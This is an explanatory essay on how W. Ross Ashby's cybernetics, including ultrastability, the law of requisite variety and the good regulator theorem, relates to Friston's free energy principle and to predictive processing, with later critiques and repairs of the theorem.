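# W. Ross Ashby's ideas in Karl Friston's free energy principle and predictive processing

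## Ashby's cybernetics and the free energy principle in outline

W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Karl Friston is a British neuroscientist at University College London who proposed the free energy principle in the mid-2000s. It is the claim that one can describe any system that persists as minimizing a statistical quantity called variational free energy. Friston and several writers close to him cite Ashby as a forerunner, and both men appear to ask how a living thing maintains itself in changing surroundings. Ashby answered in terms of limits, feedback and the number of distinct responses a regulator can make, while Friston answers in terms of probabilities.

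### Essential variables

Ashby wanted to know how a brain could be entirely mechanical and still produce behaviour that suits its circumstances. His usual example was a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. It may paw at the flames, sniff at them or walk almost into them. An experienced cat sits at a distance that keeps its skin warm, and moves back when the fire burns hotter. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) had to define survival before he could say in what sense the later behaviour is better.

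Ashby used the term essential variables for the quantities that bear closely on an animal's survival and are closely linked to one another. Systolic blood pressure is one, since a man soon dies if it drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. Hair length is not, since cutting it from four inches to one has no effect on his survival. A marked change in one essential variable sooner or later changes the others, so a rat whose pulse stops will shortly stop breathing and cool to room temperature. An experimenter can identify these variables without any theory of life, by starting members of a species from many different states and watching what happens. The effects of a large change in an inessential variable die away, whereas after a large change in an essential one the deviations grow until the animal has become something very different from what it was. The division is not sharp, and Ashby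 did not need it to be. By his definition, an animal survives as long as its behaviour takes no essential variable outside given limits.

Behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the essential variables inside those limits. Ashby took the physiology from the American physiologist Walter Cannon, who called this homeostasis. Blood glucose should not fall below about 0.06 per cent, or the tissues starve, and should not rise above about 0.18 per cent. When it drops below 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, the liver turns its stored glycogen into glucose, and the animal gets hungry. When it climbs too high, the pancreas secretes more insulin, the liver, muscles and skin take up glucose, and the kidneys excrete some of it. Ashby classed the behaviour of the cat by the fire with these mechanisms, along with houses and the springs and headlights of cars, because each reduces the variation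 in some essential variable.

Four years later, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) restated the definition in terms of sets of states. His example is a mouse that meets a cat. Afterwards the mouse may be alive, in any posture and perhaps missing an ear, or it may be in four pieces. The set of living states contains those in which the essential variables keep within their limits, and the mouse survives if the encounter takes it from one state in this set to another.

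### Ultrastability and the homeostat

A thermostat uses ordinary feedback to keep one variable, such as water temperature, within limits. It turns the heating up when the water is too cold and down when it is too warm. If one component is wired in reverse, the same device heats water that is already too hot, and the deviation grows. A kitten is not born with the right wiring for dealing with fires, so Ashby asked how a machine could acquire the right wiring without anyone putting it in.

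He solved it with a second loop around the first. Some quantities in a system act as parameters, which set how strongly and in which direction each part affects the others. Ashby made these parameters step-functions, which stay constant until one of the system's main variables reaches a critical state, then jump to a new value. Unstable feedback drives the main variables to a critical state and triggers a jump, which changes how the parts affect one another. The jumps stop only when the parameters make the feedback stable, because the main variables then stay within bounds and no longer reach a critical state. Ashby called any system that works like this ultrastable.

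Ashby also built such a system, the homeostat. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and its four main variables are the angles by which the magnets deviate from the centre. Each unit sends a current proportional to its magnet's deviation to the other three, where it runs through coils and turns their magnets. Before reaching each coil, the current passes through a switch that sets its direction and a potentiometer that sets what fraction gets through. With some settings, all four magnets settle at the centre and return there when an operator pushes one aside, but with others they swing away faster and faster.

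So far this is ordinary feedback, which may work well or badly. For the second loop, each unit has a stepping switch with 25 positions, and each position replaces the settings made by hand with its own values. Ashby took these values from a published table of random numbers, so he did not choose them to correct any particular fault. When a magnet swings out to about 45 degrees, a relay closes and the stepping switch moves from one position to the next until the magnet comes back. The four switches together allow 390,625 combinations.

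In one trial Ashby ran a single unit whose output fed back into itself, and twice reversed the connection by hand. After one reversal the magnet became unstable, and the switch moved one step and happened to reach a value that restored stability. After the other, three values failed before the fourth worked. With two units connected, he reversed the effect of one on the other, and the switch stopped at a value that compensated by reversing the return effect. He also tied two of the magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The connected units became unstable, stepped through new values and regained stability. When he removed the fibre they became unstable again, because the new values suited the machine with the fibre attached.

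An automatic pilot with its ailerons connected backwards will keep increasing an aeroplane's roll. A homeostat in its place would do so only until the roll was large enough to trigger its stepping switches. By Ashby's count, the designer of an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables must set at least a thousand parameters correctly, while the designer of an ultrastable system such as the homeostat needs to supply about six specifications.

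Ashby argued that animals learn in the same way. The psychologist O. H. Mowrer had put a rat on an electrified grid with a pedal that stopped the current. The rat jumped, ran, squealed and bit at the grid until it pressed the pedal by chance, and after the tenth trial it usually went straight to the pedal. Ashby thought that the shocks drove the excitation in the rat's brain past critical states, and that the brain's connections kept changing until a shock led to a press of the pedal. The critical states must lie well inside the lethal limits, because an animal that changes its behaviour only when its blood pressure is already fatal changes too late to survive.

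The homeostat embodies an argument from Ashby's 1947 paper, "Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System". *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019), a review of later work on the idea, credits Ashby with coining the term "self-organizing system", though the statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, reports a few older passing uses. Ashby wanted to show that a strictly deterministic machine can change its own organization, by which he meant the rule that determines its next state from its present one. Suppose an observer can see two of a system's variables but not a third, which is a step-function. The visible pair follows one rule while the hidden variable stays constant and another after it jumps. The change looks spontaneous because nothing visible accounts for it. If the description includes the hidden variable, however, a single unchanging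 rule governs the whole system, which is why Ashby, by 1962, doubted that any system strictly speaking organizes itself.

### The law of requisite variety

Ultrastability describes how a regulator might find the right responses. In the 1956 book, Ashby asked how much any regulator can achieve with a given set of responses. He framed the question as a game between two players. One represents the disturbances and picks a row of a table. The other represents the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome, which for an animal is the resulting state of its essential variables.

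Take six disturbances and two responses, and suppose that under any one response different disturbances give different outcomes, so that no letter appears twice in a column:

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | b |
| 2 | b | **a** |
| 3 | **c** | d |
| 4 | d | **c** |
| 5 | **e** | f |
| 6 | f | **e** |

A regulator that always makes the same response leaves six outcomes. One that chooses the cells in bold reduces them to three. This is the minimum, because each outcome occurs at most once in a column and so can result from at most two of the six disturbances. In general, the number of outcomes cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities variety and usually measured it by its logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction: V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).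 This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby shortened to "variety can destroy variety".

The condition about columns does not always hold. If each outcome appears k times in every column, the minimum drops by a further factor of k, because the surroundings or the body already give some disturbances the same effect. A tortoise's shell does this for most bites and blows, whatever the tortoise does. A fencer without armour has to watch each thrust and choose the right parry for it. Ashby was interested in this active kind of defence in the higher animals.

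Ashby insisted that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It is a fact about tables, so no new device could break it. The law also sets only a minimum number of outcomes, and whether an animal can survive the three that remain depends on which three they are. In 1970, Ashby and Roger Conant claimed to have proved that a good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates.

### Surprise and free energy

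Friston also begins from the narrow range of states in which an organism can live. A living fish keeps to a few of the conditions its body could be in, so it meets only a few kinds of sensation, those that go with being in water. The surprise of a sensory state s is −ln p(s), the negative logarithm of its probability. Surprise in this technical sense is not a feeling, and it depends on the creature, since being out of water is improbable for a fish but ordinary for a cat. An organism that stays within its usual range keeps its average surprise low.

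The trouble is that an organism has no way to look up p(s). Its sensations have causes that it does not observe, and to get the probability of a chill it would have to add up the probability of a chill under every possible cause. Friston's remedy, which he took over from statistical physics and machine learning, is a substitute that the organism can evaluate. It requires a generative model, p(s, x), which is a joint probability distribution over sensations s and their hidden causes x. The model combines the prior probability of each cause with the probability of each sensation given that cause. It also requires a belief, q(x), which is a probability distribution over the hidden causes and which the system's internal states encode. Variational free energy is then

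F = −ln p(s) + KL[q(x) || p(x|s)]

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief is from the posterior p(x|s), the distribution that Bayes's rule gives after the sensation. It equals Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(x|s)], which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. F is therefore an upper bound on surprise, and a system that lowers F lowers that bound. This form of F contains probabilities that the organism lacks, but F can be rewritten as Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(s, x)], which requires only the belief and the generative model.

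Suppose that an animal's surroundings are warm with prior probability 0.8 and cold with probability 0.2, and that it feels a chill with probability 0.1 when they are warm and 0.9 when they are cold. The overall probability of a chill is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and its surprise is −ln 0.26, or 1.35. If the animal feels a chill and its belief stays at the prior, F is 1.86. By Bayes's rule, the probability of cold given the chill is 0.18/0.26 = 0.69, and revising the belief to match lowers F to 1.35. Further revision can't lower F because the surprise of the chill is still 1.35, but the animal can reduce surprise by acting. If it moves into the sun and the chill stops, surprise falls to 0.30, because the probability of feeling no chill is 0.74.

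| Sensation | Belief that it is cold | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chill | 0.20 (prior) | 1.35 | 1.86 |
| Chill | 0.69 (posterior) | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| No chill | 0.69 (not yet revised) | 0.30 | 2.19 |
| No chill | 0.03 (posterior) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the third row, surprise drops as soon as the chill goes, but free energy rises and stays higher until the animal stops believing it is cold.

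Active inference is Friston's name for lowering free energy by acting on the world as well as by revising beliefs. The animal in the example avoids chills only because its model gives them a low probability, not because it has a separate reward for warmth.

### Markov blankets and predictive processing

Friston makes the claim for anything that stays distinct from its surroundings, with or without a brain. The boundary of such a thing is its Markov blanket, the set of states that statistically separates its internal states from the external ones. Once the state of the blanket is known, the internal and external states give no further information about each other. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In an animal, the natural candidates are the sense receptors and the muscles.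 Friston argues that the internal states of anything with such a boundary will change as if they encoded beliefs about the world outside and changed to minimize F. Proponents treat the principle as mathematics that no experiment can refute, much as Ashby treated his law, and they test the particular models they build with it.

Predictive processing is a narrower theory about brains. Its central claim is that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its model or to guide action. In the usual version, the cortex forms a hierarchy in which higher areas send predictions down and lower areas send errors back up, until the errors at every level are as small as possible. The brain also has to estimate how reliable each error signal is, which is called its precision. The more precise an error, the more it changes the prediction, so an animal with numb skin might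 feel something like a chill and still believe it is warm. The link with Friston's principle is mathematical. If the beliefs are Gaussian (bell curves), free energy is little more than the sum of squared prediction errors, each weighted by its precision. A brain that reduced its prediction errors in this way would be minimizing free energy. A neuroscientist can accept that without accepting that the principle applies to everything with a Markov blanket.

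## What Friston, Clark and Seth take from Ashby

Friston cites Ashby briefly, for general points about self-organization and regulation. Andy Clark, a philosopher of cognitive science, borrows one sentence about error correction. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, builds a theory of emotion on Ashby's account of how bodies regulate themselves.

### Friston's citations

In a 2010 review, Friston tried to bring the main theories of the brain under the free energy principle. He started from the ability of living things to resist disorder, for which he cited Ashby's 1947 paper and later books on self-organization by Grégoire Nicolis and Ilya Prigogine, Hermann Haken, and Stuart Kauffman. He took no definition or result from Ashby's paper.

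Friston cited other people on two points where a reader might expect Ashby. He cited the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard for the claim that physiology can be reduced almost entirely to homeostasis. He cited Hermann von Helmholtz and later psychologists such as Richard Gregory for the claim that the brain has a model of its world. Helmholtz had described perception as unconscious inference in the 1860s. Friston's references do not include Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, whose result is usually called the good regulator theorem.

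Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, argued that anything with a Markov blanket and stable long-run statistics will appear to keep itself within a limited range of states and to encode beliefs about what lies outside it. He called this combination of self-regulation and modelling "exactly consistent with the good regulator theorem". "Consistent with" is accurate, because he derives the result from the equations of a random dynamical system and never uses the theorem as a premise. For that sentence he cites Ashby's 1947 paper but not the 1970 one, which he cites in the introduction for the idea that organisms act by inferring the causes of their sensations.

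Friston went further in *Knowing one's place* (2015), in which he, Levin and colleagues asked how the cells of an embryo arrange themselves into a body of the right shape. They simulated eight identical cells that started at the same location, and gave each one the same model of a simple organism with a head, a body and a tail. The model predicted which chemical signals a cell would receive at each position in the finished organism. Each cell moved and changed the signals it released so that the signals it received would match its predictions. Free energy was lowest when every cell was in a different place and had correctly inferred which place it was in.

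These cells predict signals from a body that does not exist until the cells build it. Friston and colleagues linked this to the good regulator theorem and concluded that a system can become "the author of its environment". That goes well beyond the game in Ashby's 1956 book, where the regulator can choose a column but cannot alter the table.

In the same paper they wrote that free energy minimization bears out two observations from "the inception of cybernetics", the good regulator theorem and the law of requisite variety. They supported the theorem by pointing out that variational free energy depends on a model of how external states produce sensory ones. They cited Ashby's 1947 paper, which predates both results, and the 1970 paper for the two observations together. They cited the 1956 book, where Ashby set out the law, for the use of goal-seeking models in cybernetics instead.

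Friston's 2013 result agreed with the theorem, but later writers have put the relation more strongly. Rorot (2021), in *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, wrote that the free energy principle "cashes out" the theorem. In discussing attention, Rorot also used the theorem as a premise, arguing that the brain must in some way model the precision of its signals in order to manage it.

### Friston's version of requisite variety

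The 2015 argument for requisite variety starts from the fact that free energy falls to the level of surprise only when a system's belief matches the posterior. The internal states that encode the belief must therefore be able to specify the posterior's sufficient statistics, which are the numbers on which it depends. For a bell curve, these are the mean and the variance. Friston and colleagues concluded that the "cardinality" of the internal states must equal or exceed that of the sufficient statistics. Cardinality must mean the number of independent variables here, because in the strict mathematical sense a line has as many points as a plane.

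Suppose an animal feels a chill, which could come from cold air or from wind. The colder the air, the less wind it takes to explain the chill, so the animal's beliefs about the two causes should be correlated. If the posterior is Gaussian, it takes five numbers to specify: a mean and a variance for each cause, and the correlation between them. An animal with four internal variables could encode the means and variances, but would have to treat the causes as unrelated. If the true correlation is −0.8, the best belief it can form has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.51 from the posterior. Its free energy will stay at least that far above surprise, however long it revises the belief.

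Ashby counted responses. In his game with six disturbances and two responses, an exact posterior over the disturbances takes five numbers, because the six probabilities must sum to one. An animal with internal variables for all five meets Friston's condition and may know exactly which disturbance it faces, but with only two responses it is still left with at least three outcomes. An animal that could not move might also meet the condition.

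The two requirements overlap. Ashby pointed out in 1956 that a regulator's ability to regulate is limited by how much information it can carry from the disturbance to the response, and in Friston's scheme the internal states are part of that route. A system that registers no difference between two disturbances cannot respond differently to them. Friston and his co-authors derived a condition on how much a regulator must register for its beliefs to be exact. Ashby's limit on outcomes also depends on how much the regulator can do, which they do not take into account.

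### Influence or later recognition

These citations do not show that Friston got his ideas from Ashby. He took the mathematics of variational free energy from the physicist Richard Feynman and from work in machine learning by Geoffrey Hinton and others. In 2006, Friston and two colleagues published an early overview of the principle that was mainly about perception, and the forerunner they acknowledged was Helmholtz. In the 2010 review, Friston already claimed that an agent must have a model of its world, but he did not mention the good regulator theorem. He had therefore reached that claim by another route before he connected it with the theorem in print.

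Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, described cybernetics as one of the "alternative origins" of the idea that the brain performs Bayesian inference. As is usual, they also traced the idea to Helmholtz. This reads more like recognizing a forerunner than acknowledging a debt. But Ashby's 1947 paper is among the first works Friston cites in the 2010 review, and Friston, who trained as a psychiatrist, could have absorbed Ashby's ideas long before he had reason to cite them. The published record does not settle whether he drew on Ashby or only later recognized him as a forerunner, because we cannot tell from citations when an author first encountered an idea.

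### Clark and the error-correction remark

Clark opened a 2013 article on predictive processing with a remark of Ashby's: "The whole function of the brain is summed up in: error correction." In his first note, Clark describes it as an undated aphorism from the online archive of Ashby's papers. Ashby wrote his aphorisms by hand in a card index. He did not specify in this one what counts as an error.

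Clark conceded that the remark was vague, and took the errors to be prediction errors. He argued that "dumb" processes that only reduce these errors can leave a brain with a rich model of the world, because a model that captures the causes of its input will predict that input better. Ashby also wanted to explain intelligent behaviour without putting anything intelligent inside the machine. Another of his cards reads, "The brain has no brain inside to guide it."

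But Clark credits the main idea, that the senses infer causes from their effects, to Helmholtz. Clark's idea of error also differs from Ashby's. In *Design for a Brain*, an error occurs when an essential variable leaves its limits, whereas for Clark it occurs when a prediction fails. An animal that is freezing to death may predict its own chill perfectly, so it has no error in Clark's sense but a fatal one in Ashby's. Under Friston's principle, the animal has an error in both senses, because its model makes severe cold improbable from the start. Without such an assumption, a brain could correct all its prediction errors and still let the body die.

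The philosophers Paco Calvo and John Symons, with Emma Martín, have objected that error correction cannot fully account for what the brain does. Some of what Ashby wrote supports them. He argued in the 1956 book that a regulator which responds only to errors can never be perfect, because it cannot act until there is an error. A regulator that detects the disturbance itself can act before any harm is done. On one of his cards he called the error-controlled servomechanism "a brain without eyes". Clark's theory avoids this weakness, since a brain that predicts can also act in advance. But then prediction explains as much of the brain's success as correction does, and the aphorism leaves prediction out.

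### Seth and the regulation of the body

Seth relies on Ashby much more. In a 2015 essay he argued that predictive processing has roots in cybernetics as well as in Helmholtz, and he took a premise from each of three works. The first, from *Design for a Brain*, is that survival depends on homeostasis, with ultrastability to restore it when ordinary feedback fails. The second is the law of requisite variety, from the 1956 book, which he used to argue that a controller needs enough complexity to deal with whatever disturbs it. The third is Conant and Ashby's claim that such a controller must contain a model of what it controls, which for an animal is the body and the environment together.

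Seth stated the second premise too strongly when he wrote that a successful controller must be able to enter at least as many states as the system it controls. Ashby's law does not require this, because the number of responses an animal needs depends on which outcomes it can survive. The rest of Seth's argument depends only on the weaker claim that a controller with too few responses will fail.

Seth starts with a body whose essential variables have to stay within limits, and concludes that the brain perceives because it could not otherwise control them. Helmholtz's followers usually start with a brain that has to find out what is in the world, and bring in action afterwards. Seth knew that his conclusion was an unusual one to draw from cybernetics, which roboticists more often cite to show that simple machines can behave purposefully without internal models. He answered that a simple mechanism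 is enough where each disturbance calls for one straightforward response, but that inference becomes worthwhile when the same sensation can have many causes.

If control of the body comes first, prediction should matter most for signals from inside the body. Unexpected sights are often harmless, and an animal may even seek them out, but an unexpected level of oxygen in its blood is nearly always harmful. This reasoning led Seth to interoceptive inference, the theory that the brain predicts and controls the body's internal signals in the same way it predicts what it sees, and that these predictions underlie emotion.

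Seth's example, like one of Ashby's, is a fall in blood sugar. The brain expects a stable level, so the fall produces prediction errors, to which the brain gives high precision. These errors change its expectations about the state of the body, and the animal feels hungry. But the brain does not expect to stay hungry, so further errors arise at higher levels, where it combines signals from the body with signals from outside. The animal can remove these errors by breaking down fat or by finding something to eat. Which it does depends on the precision of the various errors, which depends in turn on whether food is within reach. Ashby had listed similar responses, including hunger, and Seth adds an account of how the brain chooses between them and why one of them comes with a feeling.

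Seth and Friston proposed that the brain's predictions about the body act as set-points, and that reflexes change heart rate, blood pressure and other variables until signals from the body match the predictions. The models behind these predictions are for controlling the body, and need not describe it accurately. A person can move their eyes to check a guess about what they are looking at, but would be unwise to raise their blood pressure to a dangerous level to see whether it comes down again. Seth and Friston quoted the title of Conant and Ashby's paper to support the idea that such models are for control.

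Seth and Friston acknowledged that direct evidence for or against interoceptive predictions was still lacking when they wrote. They cited experiments in which participants felt that a virtual hand or body was their own when it flashed in time with their heartbeat. This illusion suggests that the brain combines internal and external signals to work out what belongs to its body, but it does not show that the internal signals are prediction errors.

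Seth takes the purpose of the system and its two loops from Ashby, but not the use of prediction. The homeostat tries settings at random, but Seth allows the second loop to use a model, so the animal can choose a response without trying the bad ones first.

### Helmholtz or Ashby

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy defends the reading of predictive processing that stays closest to Helmholtz. He compares the brain to a scientist that forms hypotheses about the hidden causes of its sensations and tests them against the evidence. Its actions are like experiments that help it decide between rival hypotheses. Hohwy also asked why a brain ought to minimize prediction error. He answered that an organism that fails to do so will fall into disorder and die. He could not answer that minimizing prediction error leads to true representations, because he wanted to use prediction error to explain what makes a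 representation true.

Bruineberg (2018), in *Anticipating Affordances*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Amsterdam, agreed that the justification must come from survival, but argued that this undermines the comparison with science. If a man is standing under a shower that is much too hot, the hypothesis that best explains his sensations is that the shower is much too hot, and any experiment he carries out will confirm it. A scientist would accept the hypothesis and stop there, but the man turns down the heat. For free energy minimization to produce this result, his brain must treat being scalded as so improbable that it changes the water temperature rather than its expectation of being comfortable. Bruineberg called such a brain a "crooked scientist", one who is committed to the theory "I am alive" and manipulates the world until the evidence fits.

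This is a good argument against the view that the brain's ultimate aim is an accurate picture of the world, though it does not show that the brain can do without one. The man still has to work out that the water is hot and where the tap is, and if he has shampoo in his eyes he may first have to feel along the wall. Bruineberg accepted this, and held that such fact-finding serves the aim of reaching a better state. Some of Friston's later mathematics fits this view, since it divides the value of an action into what the agent learns from it and how far it moves the agent towards the states it prefers. Hohwy could reply that a scientist with very strong prior beliefs is still performing inference. That is true of the mathematics, but the needs of the body determine those priors, and Ashby and Seth start from those needs.

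For this reason Bruineberg thought the cybernetic reading explained action better than Hohwy's. But it is also limited, because essential variables explain only some of what people do. A philosopher's need for food does not determine how she will finish a sentence, and she may skip dinner to finish the paper. Bruineberg looked to skills and social practices for people's other goals. Ashby's law applies to these goals too, because it holds for any set of outcomes that someone wants to bring about, but it does not explain why anyone wants them.

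The cybernetic reading also changes what the brain has to model. Discovering hidden causes requires a model of the environment, whereas keeping the animal in a good state, Bruineberg argued, requires a model of the animal in its environment, including what will happen to the animal when it acts.

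## Whether good regulation requires a model

Seth could cite a theorem for his premise that a controller must contain a model of what it controls. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) noted that engineers who modelled the air traffic around New York or the hormones of pregnant sheep regarded a model as optional. Many people had also suggested that the brain might model its environment, and Conant and Ashby claimed to have proved that it must.

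### The theorem

Their set-up resembles Ashby's 1956 game. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, the disturbances include the bird's angle of flight, the wind and the light. They affect both the system (the bird and the gun) and the regulator (the hunter's brain). The system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome.

Conant and Ashby first called a regulator good if every outcome belongs to a set of good ones, such as shots that hit. For their proof, they instead called it good if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy, −Σ p(z) log p(z), measures how widely the outcomes z are scattered and is zero if the same outcome always occurs. Its advantage is that it also applies to outcomes people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a net.

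Suppose that a system has three equally likely states and the regulator has two responses:

| Response | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A regulator that always makes response a gets outcome 1 a third of the time, and the entropy of its outcomes is 0.92 bits. If it makes response a in state 1 and b in state 2, it always gets outcome 0, whatever it does in state 3, so the entropy is zero.

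The proof first shows that an optimal regulator never mixes responses that have different outcomes in the same state. Suppose the regulator tosses a coin between *a* and *b* in state 1 and otherwise responds correctly. Outcome 1 then occurs a sixth of the time, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. Choosing *a* more often makes the two outcomes' probabilities more unequal, which lowers the entropy. Some shift of this kind can always improve a regulator that mixes outcomes in this way, so such a regulator is not optimal.

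If an optimal regulator has several responses to one state of the system, they must all have the same outcome, so it needs only one of them. Keeping one response for each state leaves a regulator whose response is a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby called this the simplest optimal regulator. They counted it as a model because its responses are the system's states "as seen through a mapping".

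### What the proof leaves out

Conant and Ashby's proof does not cover every good regulator, despite the paper's title. For example, a regulator that makes response a in state 1 and response b in state 2, and chooses between them by coin toss in state 3, is optimal, but its response is not a function of the state. Conant and Ashby conceded that such regulators exist and are not models, but described them as "unnecessarily complex".

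The regulators that do qualify as models may have very little to do with the system. If the example had another response, c, that gave outcome 0 in all three states, a regulator that always made response c would be optimal. Its response would be a constant function of the state, so the regulator would count as a model of a system that it ignores. The philosopher Imran Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, gives the example of a golf green that slopes so that every putt goes in. A player who always holds the putter at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator, but the angle does not model the position of the hole.

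Conant and Ashby acknowledged that "model" and "isomorphism" have so many possible definitions that one could make almost any claim true by adjusting them. In their abstract, they claim an isomorphism, which normally means a one-to-one correspondence, but the mapping in their proof can send every state to the same response.

The mathematician John Baez got stuck trying to follow Conant and Ashby's paper. He complained in a 2016 blog post that it does not clearly state the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion, and he offered his own guess at its core. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth called the paper's title and summary the most misleading he had seen on a mathematical paper. He objected to its weak definition of a model and to the perfect information given to the regulator in the proof. Conant and Ashby's diagram shows a regulator that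 receives information about the disturbances, but in their mathematics it can choose its response by observing the system's state directly. A regulator that copied that state would count as a model of it.

Entropy is also an odd measure of success if one starts from Ashby's essential variables. If an animal dies whatever happens, its outcome has zero entropy. A commenter on Wentworth's post made the same point with the example of a regulator that lets the streets fill with rubbish because it can guarantee no other result. Wentworth replied that one can usually choose the outcome variable so that low entropy corresponds to good results. That is fair, but the choice then has to account for everything that makes an outcome good for the animal.

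The most serious problem for Friston and Seth is that this kind of model is not a generative model. A generative model lets an animal infer the likelihood of cold from a chill. Conant and Ashby's model maps states to responses. It contains no sensations, and the states are not hidden. It doesn't have to contain probabilities either. In the example, the same responses are optimal whether state 3 occurs every day or once a century. It may even be impossible to recover the state from the response, since a regulator can make response a in both state 1 and state 3.

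### The Watt governor

Seth allows that a regulator's model may be implicit. One of his examples is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a nearly constant speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and raise the arms, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

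The angle of a centrifugal governor's arms depends on the speed of the engine, so in a loose sense the governor reflects what it controls. But the philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in the 1990s as an example of control without representation. The arms do not predict the engine's speed. Their angle and the speed continuously affect each other. The governor also responds only to errors, a weakness that Ashby had pointed out in 1956. Conant and Ashby's example of a better regulator is a cow in a stream of icy air. Its skin detects the cold, so its brain temperature rises without falling first.

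In 2018, Seth and the psychologist Manos Tsakiris distinguished having a model from being one. An organism has a model if some of its states encode expectations about the causes of its sensations. It can be a model merely because its structure and behaviour reflect regularities in its surroundings, as the governor's do. Even if the 1970 theorem had no faults, it would show only that a regulator is a model, while Seth's theory of emotion requires a brain that has one.

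Some of Friston's work relies on the weaker sense. According to Thobani, a 2020 paper by Friston and two co-authors takes the theorem to mean that the model is in the controller's dynamics, including its actions over time. Thobani warns that this reading may be too permissive, and suggests that a real model must make predictions that an agent can use. It should probably also work to some extent without constant input, so that an animal can consider an action before taking it. Seth's version of Ashby's second loop, in which the animal rejects bad responses without trying them, requires a model of this kind.

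### Repairs to the theorem

Wentworth found conditions under which a regulator does have to store something like a belief. The regulator receives information in two batches and can respond only after the second, which determines what decision it faces. To save memory, it keeps as little of the first batch as it can without making worse decisions.

Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the morning and must decide in the afternoon whether to cross a clearing for food. If the food is always worth the same, the animal only needs to remember whether the risk of a predator was above or below a certain level. If the food's value varies, the acceptable risk varies too, and the animal may have to remember the probability itself. Wentworth proved that if the possible decisions are varied enough that any difference in the probabilities matters to at least one of them, the smallest memory that allows perfect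 decisions is equivalent to the Bayesian posterior over the system's states. This is close to what Friston calls a belief, and it supports Seth's view that inference is useful when simple responses are not enough. But the proof assumes perfect decisions and the smallest possible memory, and real animals have neither.

Control engineers have a more rigorous relative of the theorem, the internal model principle, which dates from the 1970s. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind a general version. An environment, which nothing else affects, produces disturbances that act on a plant, the thing to be regulated. A controller observes the plant completely and acts on it. Wherever the system starts, it must eventually reach its target states and stay there. From then on, the controller must run without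 any influence from the plant.

Under these assumptions, the controller's states change in step with those of the whole system. For example, a sluice gate might be open while the tide is rising or falling and closed at high and low water. The gate has two states and the tide has four, but whenever the tide changes state, so does the gate. To conclude that the controller models the environment alone, engineers also have to assume that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues found this assumption hard to justify. They also pointed out that many controllers never run by themselves, because they have to keep responding to noise.

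They then showed that an observer can interpret such a controller as a Bayesian reasoner. In this interpretation, the open gate "believes" that the tide is rising or falling. These beliefs follow a fixed course, like a printed tide table, and no observation changes it, whereas Friston's animals revise their beliefs when they feel a chill. Thobani adds that the principle's definition of a model is still too permissive. A bicycle's suspension spring can meet it, because the spring's length varies with the height of the ground. A rock on a beach can also meet it, if the rock contains a natural clock and its position depends on the height of the first wave that hit it. The time and the position together determine the height of every later wave, though the rock does not use them.

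Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a theorem that does apply to every good regulator. They returned to defining regulation as staying within a set of good states, and dropped the requirement that the regulator observe everything. They call an agent a good regulator if some collection of combined states of agent and environment contains only good states, each leading only to states in the collection.

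A thermostat can illustrate the proof. It turns a heater on when the room cools to 19 degrees and off when it warms to 21, and the temperature changes by one degree at each step. The system goes through a cycle of four combined states:

| Heater | Room temperature | What an observer can attribute to the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | "It is 19 or 20" |
| On | 20 | "It is 19 or 20" |
| Off | 21 | "It is 20 or 21" |
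| Off | 20 | "It is 20 or 21" |

The attributed belief is the list of temperatures that occur in the cycle with that state of the heater. It changes as a reasoner's belief might. Someone who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 and the heater is on can infer that the next temperature will be 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 21, the heater goes off and the belief becomes "20 or 21". The reasoner could have concluded that the temperature was exactly 21, but Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to lose information. The attribution works because the cycle is closed, so the next temperature is always one that the next belief includes. The proof generalizes this to any closed collection of states.

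The theorem also covers an animal that regulates its own body temperature, and the model is still one of its environment. But the observer decides what counts as the agent, which states are good and which collection to use, so the model is partly the observer's. The model can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, however complicated the door's movements are. A detective who eliminates suspects has beliefs that change with the evidence, and most animals presumably fall between the two. The beliefs also contain no probabilities, and Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend the theorem to systems that change at random. The theorem therefore does not supply the generative model that Friston's calculations need.

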